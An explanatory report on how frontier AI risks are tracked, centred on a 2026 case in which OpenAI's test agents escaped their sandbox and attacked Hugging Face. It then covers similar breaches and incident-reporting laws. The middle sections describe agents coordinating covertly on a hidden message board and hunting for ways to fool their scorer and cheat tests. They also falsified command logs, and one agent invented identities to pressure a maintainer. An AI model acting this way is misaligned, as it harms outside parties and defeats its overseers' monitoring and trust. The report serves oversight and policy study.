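# How AI developers and governments gather information about frontier risks and threats

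## Who needs to know what, and where the information comes from

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them or compete with one another, gather information on three subjects: what rival developers' models can do, what regulators intend, and where AI systems are causing harm or helping people cause it. They focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Much of the important information about these models is private, because a company can train, test and use one internally before anyone outside hears of it.

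Developers track their rivals' capabilities to decide when to release a model and how much caution to commit to under their own safety policies. Governments track capabilities for national security reasons, to learn how far ahead or behind another country's laboratories are and whether export controls on chips are having any effect. Regulators' plans matter most to developers, since a new rule on testing or reporting can move a release date, though governments also read each other's drafts. Everyone needs to know about hazards, but no one has all the information. A developer can see a criminal using its chatbot but not who the victim is. The victim's security staff can detect the break-in without knowing that it was carried out by an AI agent, a model that performs multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line.

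### The routes

A developer's most immediate source is its own logs, which record what users asked and what models did. They provide threat intelligence, which is evidence about who is attacking or misusing a system, how and why. The developer decides what to record, how long to keep it and whom to show. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to collecting logs of all critical AI-development activity in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

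Logs mislead mostly because they are incomplete. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the compute (chips and processing time) they use, which gives developers a continuing reason to monitor less. Someone also has to search the logs for problems. Anthropic reported finding evidence of real-world breaches by its own models after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have no logs of what most users do.

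Privileged access lets outsiders test models that are not available to the public. The testers include private evaluators and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. CAISI became CAISSI in 2026, when the administration adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

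Developers still control outside assessors' access to information. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for Apollo, which will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz considers this a credible start but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo's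 reports may therefore omit the evidence for some conclusions, but readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

Even with perfect access, test results can be unrepresentative because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Anthropic gives this as a reason for offering no guarantees about misaligned models, since the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous capability calls for, treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score.

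Reports are a third route. An incident report describes a harmful or unauthorised event after the fact, and usually goes from a developer to an authority. Some laws require such reports, and companies submit others voluntarily. In both cases, the author often has the most to lose from being candid. Companies also publish information about their own models when nothing has gone wrong. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* presented them as a step towards a shared measure of progress. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,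 acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Rivals can see from the figures how fast OpenAI believes it is improving, but can hardly use them to tell which company is ahead.

Open-source intelligence is the name for findings drawn from material anyone may lawfully obtain without special permission, such as papers, company filings, permits and satellite images. Planning offices keep the permits and satellite operators take the images, but the company under study writes its own filings and chooses which results to publish. These records reveal more about what goes into building a model than about what the model can do. A satellite image of a data centre shows the building and its cooling plant, but very little about the model inside. Published test scores can mislead because of distillation, the training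 of one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer part of the second model's ability. An observer who takes the resulting score as a measure of the developer's own research will overrate that research.

Insiders know things that permits and test scores don't reveal, but their employer controls much of what they can learn and say. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could impede them from publicly raising safety concerns. The July 2026 revision of that policy requires Anthropic to share completely unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. Insiders can mislead because each sees only part of the company and may take it for the whole, or because they have a grievance or a stake in the share price.

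Whoever steals information through espionage controls it afterwards and seldom publishes enough for anyone else to check it. The target can also plant false material. Security plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, included using fake model weights (the file of trained parameters that a thief would want most) as bait to detect intruders and study their tactics.

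Finally, governments share information with each other. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. Each government decides what to disclose and when, and may slant its account to help its position in an unrelated negotiation. The other government therefore needs a second source before it can rely much on the report.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

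People in the field often treat several of these exchanges as one activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to separate them in May 2026. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
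|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning together and preventing harm | Continuous, whether or not anything has happened | Among companies, researchers and governments, each giving and receiving |
| Incident reporting | Keeping an authority aware of safety and security across the industry | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containing the damage and repairing it | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Varies with the case |

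Sharing between companies depends on trust, and companies will tell their competitors less about a weakness if doing so also creates a duty to report it to a regulator. The usefulness of those reports depends on how an incident is defined. If the definition is too broad, serious cases get lost among minor ones, and if it is vague, companies interpret it differently and nobody can compare the results. Deadlines that assume the company already knows the root cause give the authority an early and unreliable account. Governments also need staff who can act on the reports they collect.

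The argument is weakest on near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, such as the sharing agreement its members signed in March 2025, because it argues that compulsory reporting of every anomaly would overwhelm the regulator and discourage openness. It may be right about the volume, but it speaks for the companies that would have to report, and under its scheme a regulator would learn of most near misses only if a company chose to disclose them. Near misses are among the earliest signs of a new hazard, so a government trying to anticipate hazards would lose useful information.

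### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI also need to know about their competitors because both have made parts of their safety policies depend on what other developers do. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). One of the people who pushed for the change argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace.

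The version in force from 8 July 2026 contains three commitments about competitors, two of which concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

- Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
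- Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can, if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety.
- Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying anything, if it has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a markedly better safeguard which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost.

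To establish that it has a lead, Anthropic would have to show that no serious laboratory will catch up soon, including any that keep their best models unannounced. The condition for matching competitors' protection can go unmet because of one secretive company, however open the others are. Evidence that a competitor has a single better safeguard is easier to get, since the competitor may publish the method, and it triggers the mildest duty. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In November 2026 it voluntarily delayed its next large training run by six weeks, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

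Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the company may lower its own requirements in a risk area if a competitor develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. The clause dates from April 2025, when it appeared in the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the competitor has done this. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

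It is simple to confirm that a competitor has released such a system, but harder to confirm that one has developed it in private. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, mentioned only releases. In either case, OpenAI would need to know what safeguards the competitor uses, many of which are invisible from outside, and measure them well enough to show that its own are stronger. The framework sets a lower standard for judging whether OpenAI's safeguards for a new model are sufficient. There, OpenAI takes into account the existing risk from other companies' models, using "any public evidence" of their safeguards. Weak information about rivals can therefore influence a release decision without meeting the test of rigorous confirmation.

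The two companies' clauses differ most when the evidence is missing. In that case OpenAI's safeguards stay where they are, while Anthropic has no duty to delay and can decide for itself whether to do so. Missing evidence seems to be normal. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI said it was making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave as an example its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models that September.

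### Four questions

Claims about rivals, rules and hazards differ greatly in quality, and four questions help to sort them.

If the victim of an attack noticed it before the developer whose model carried it out, the developer's logs were incomplete or nobody was reading them.

The time from an event to its discovery (the detection delay) needs to be measured separately from the time between discovery and telling those affected or an authority (the notice delay). A long detection delay usually points to poor monitoring, while a long notice delay reflects a choice, either to investigate properly or to put off embarrassment.

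Claims differ in who can check them. Anyone with the money can buy a second satellite image of a construction site, but only OpenAI can rerun its perplexity code. This matters most for attribution, the judgement of who or what was behind an action, because the accuser often holds most of the evidence. An honest accuser states how confident they are in the attribution.

Some gaps in the information are visible, such as a declared redaction or a refused attestation. Others are discovered only when a different source contradicts the first account, which may happen months later or never.

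## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to find out that its own agents were the likely source.

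| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access | Does not notice the attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that evidence from the two investigations matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
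| 21 July | | Announces that its models were behind the breach |
| 27 July | Publishes a technical timeline | |
| 26 August | | Publishes a technical report, on the same day as outside investigators |

### What the victim could see

Hugging Face uses language models to sort real security signals from everyday noise, and this system flagged the intrusion. By 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. From the log it could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish, which credentials the agents had touched, and which of their actions were decoys. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

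Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log. It suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because the agents belonged to a developer testing an unreleased model. A victim's records consist mostly of commands and addresses, which look much the same whichever model produced them.

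Hugging Face learned more over the following days, and its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline starts two days before the break-in because investigators also recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine used to launch the intrusion, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat intelligence team. The agents had stored working material in two public Hugging Face repositories, where the team's own monitoring catalogued 544 items and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files. The agents uploaded the material over less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

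Hugging Face was in the best position to assess the damage. According to an account reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The choice of datasets was a clue to the motive, but it could not establish why the agents wanted them.

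### What only the developer could see

OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work, and it had received warnings since May. OpenAI's technical report describes several:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
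- On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed cyber tests two days later.

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The intrusion at Hugging Face began four days after testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

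OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, but this is only part of the explanation. Alerts went off, and people investigated them. The investigators seem to have repaired each fault they found without asking what the agents would try next, and their findings did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

On 19 July, an alert about later test runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, finally led OpenAI to discover the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had missed that attack entirely. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the company might have remained unaware for much longer.

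### How the two investigations met

On 20 July OpenAI's responders examined an account on an outside storage service that the agents had used to stage their attacks. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in to its own systems. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

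Matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since several attackers can obtain the same leaked password. But Hugging Face reported that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, which were much more specific. Hugging Face may have found the server name only after its disclosure on 16 July, or may not have recognised it as OpenAI's. In either case, it needed OpenAI to explain the name, while OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials in its files came from a real break-in.

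The attribution is stronger than most in computer security because OpenAI accepted responsibility against its own interest, the victim's records matched OpenAI's account, and outside investigators later read the agents' transcripts.

The companies' accounts differ over when they first spoke. Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, and three other people told Reuters that it was on or around 20 July (*OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, carried by Republic World). OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July. By its own dates, OpenAI knew that day that autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face and asked, as a customer, only whether it was among the victims. The two accounts could both be true if that question went through a routine support channel. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked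 to describe them.

For four days, the public knew that an autonomous system had broken into a major AI platform, but nobody could say whose it was. Schneier argues that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have become an international crisis. A government under pressure to respond during those four days would have had little information to act on. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

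### The outside investigation

OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work and findings. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI from 29 July but spent six in total, as OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

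The team could not search OpenAI's systems or question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. It spoke to nine researchers in some depth and worked from two datasets that OpenAI supplied: a copy of the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way cannot show how common it was for agents to join in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95%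 of the relevant activity on the board.

About 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% quickly joined. Their chains of thought showed that they recognised the activity as outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

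METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas Fortune had reported in late July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks worked out within hours how to produce the correct final answer without doing the exercise. However, they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had never implemented such a check. They therefore looked for ways to fool the program and went to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

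Hugging Face could not have established this from its own records, because an agent looking for answers would have opened the same datasets as one looking for clues about the scorer. Better protection for answer keys would not have removed the main reason for the attack, but weeding out impossible tasks might have removed much of it.

The account of motive is less certain than the counts of agents and messages, for two reasons. First, the agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and in about 7% of the transcripts at least one recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Second, there was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

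These analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing and made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch its analysis agents lying but was not confident that it would have. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that the agents under review only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An overly charitable analyst would tend to reach this conclusion, so it deserves more caution than the figure of 700 attackers.

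OpenAI's terms also limited what the team could investigate. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Nor did it examine the events of May or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. METR has therefore not independently confirmed OpenAI's account of the alerts it missed, which is the part most damaging to the company.

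OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to publish thirty of the more than one hundred raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly says otherwise. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

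### Other companies check their records

OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to look through their old test logs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest breach may have gone undetected for three months or more. Anthropic had the logs throughout, but apparently nobody had searched them for this kind of event.

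Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August and attributed it to a mistake by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers had invented a name for the target company in a simulated attack without realising that it matched a real web domain, and that the test environment had internet access. It reports that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain, although nobody had instructed them to leave the simulation.

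Irregular described Meta's incident as the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The blog onyxdigital therefore counts four incidents at two developers and argues that they were substantially one engineering failure. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website during a misconfigured Irregular test, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI said the model had mistaken the website for part of the simulation.

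ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and information governance specialists, warns against treating the summer's disclosures as repeats of the same escape. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be closed, while Irregular had left a connection open by mistake. Someone who only counted disclosures would overestimate how often models break out of secure tests and miss that several developers depended on the same contractor. Irregular was in a position to spot the common fault before any of its clients, but a client gave the first public account.

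Google also had an incident during an outside evaluation, but confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper asked. It is hard to measure how long Google took to give notice without knowing when it found the problem. The sequence still differs from Anthropic's, because Google told the public nothing until outsiders knew enough to ask.

UK AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise, most of it by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, according to Mint, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Monitoring outgoing network traffic, as UK AISI did, can detect such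 activity even when nobody has read the transcripts.

OpenAI's later review found many more cases. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *What Also Happened* that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, beginning with those whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Without a definition of an incident, the number is a poor measure of harm, but it suggests that the cases already public were a small fraction of those in the logs. OpenAI published anonymised summaries, which readers can't compare with the victims' records without knowing who the victims are. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI let the targets decide whether to go public.

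Two reports from November 2026 avoided that problem. One came from Trajectory Labs, which had been running an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and the other from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose website the agents had targeted. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, without gaining access to private data. Epoch AI is the better source on what the agents reached, because it holds the website's records, while Trajectory Labs is the better source on the agents' instructions and the test's setup. Since each organisation named the other, readers can check the accounts against each other, and neither organisation can easily leave out an event that the other has described. The notice delay was also only about a month, though the stakes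 were much lower than at Hugging Face.

### Is voluntary investigation enough?

The best argument for leaving investigations to the developers is the quality of the evidence METR obtained. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI gave outsiders the raw reasoning of more than a thousand agents, and it supplied more data when they found gaps. The investigation corrected the public explanation of the motive for the attack, even though this meant revealing that OpenAI had set its agents impossible tasks. A company answering a legal demand might have handed over the minimum and had its lawyers contest the rest.

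However, the case is a poor guide to how developers behave when they have more freedom over whether to disclose. By 20 July, Hugging Face had published its disclosure, reported the attack to law enforcement and collected evidence that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI could no longer realistically keep quiet, whatever the law required. Developers have much more choice when the victim has noticed nothing, and their record in those cases is mixed. Anthropic investigated and published its findings within ten days of OpenAI's announcement. Google's incident became public because a newspaper asked about it, and most of the third parties in OpenAI's review remain anonymous.

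Voluntary access also produced much better evidence about the agents than about the company. According to The Decoder, shortly before METR began work at OpenAI, it had called on developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR proposed asking, among other things, whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Its agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions.

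METR's concern about discouraging future invitations is a reason to doubt that goodwill alone would produce better terms. An investigator that depends on invitations has to consider how the next company will react to its report. A rule requiring an outside investigation above some level of severity would remove much of that pressure, and could put the missed alerts within scope. But a developer that must hand every serious incident to outside investigators has less reason to search its old logs as Anthropic did. The rule would therefore also need to require such searches, and to define an incident narrowly enough that investigators are not left with tens of thousands of cases.

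## Incident reporting duties in the United States and the European Union

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already had laws requiring developers to report serious AI incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The intrusion probably falls below the threshold that all three states use. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers it, but OpenAI told the EU about it.

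### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

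Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. California can use these summaries to learn about unreleased models before an incident occurs, but they contain only the developer's own conclusions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word from California but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer in California might argue that it has not discovered an incident until it finishes investigating, but that would be harder to argue in Illinois. Developers report to the state's emergency management agency and its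 attorney general. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, but only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no fine if they fail to do so.

New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline and uses essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank.

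In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act sets no deadline in days. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reporting security incidents and taking corrective measures, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* explains.

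| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | New York State | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2027 |
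| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Sources differ on when incident reporting duties begin under the Illinois Act. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracking service, both say that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Carahsoft lists incident reporting among the duties that begin then. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, can be read as starting all the core duties in 2028. However, the Act sets that date for safety frameworks and independent audits, and its section on incidents has no separate starting date.

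### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

In the state laws, any one of four events counts as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The intrusion injured nobody, so it would not qualify whatever the agents had taken.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents' conduct fits the definition of such a risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. The scale does not. The definition requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
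- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody came to physical harm.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause leaves much room for argument, since it requires neither injury nor damage. ExploitGym tested the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. The agents' falsified records and search for ways to fool the scoring program may count as deception, although OpenAI could reply that all the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests. It is harder to say whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Seven hundred agents cooperating in an attack on a real company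 looks like evidence that it did, but the law does not define how large an increase is material, and the developer makes the first judgement.

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI. The clauses that require injury or enormous damage support this conclusion. It is more open to challenge under the deception clause, although Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

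A shorter deadline would not have helped. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and announced their involvement the next day, within even the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. The damaging delay came earlier, when OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that delay. A duty to report the warnings OpenAI received in May and June might have alerted the authorities before the attack. But those warnings involved no injury or large-scale damage, so the state laws would not have covered them either, unless the deception clause applied.

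The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face intrusion, which led to none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The exemption gives OpenAI at most a partial defence, because it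 may fit the research model that ran most of the agents, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### OpenAI's notice and the EU inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew of them, according to officials quoted in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of identifying its agents.

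OpenAI probably reported the incident for practical reasons. It had signed the code of practice, the Commission's guidance suggested that it should report, and the AI Office would be able to impose fines from 2 August. OpenAI also had little to lose by reporting, because it was about to announce the incident anyway.

OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about a much less damaging case. Between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board, according to four researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The agents made 14,666 changes to the wiki, and some tried to exploit its security flaws. The report suggests that OpenAI would rather notify the EU when in doubt than risk breaking the rules. But the Commission's spokesman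 would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after learning that the researchers had found the agents.

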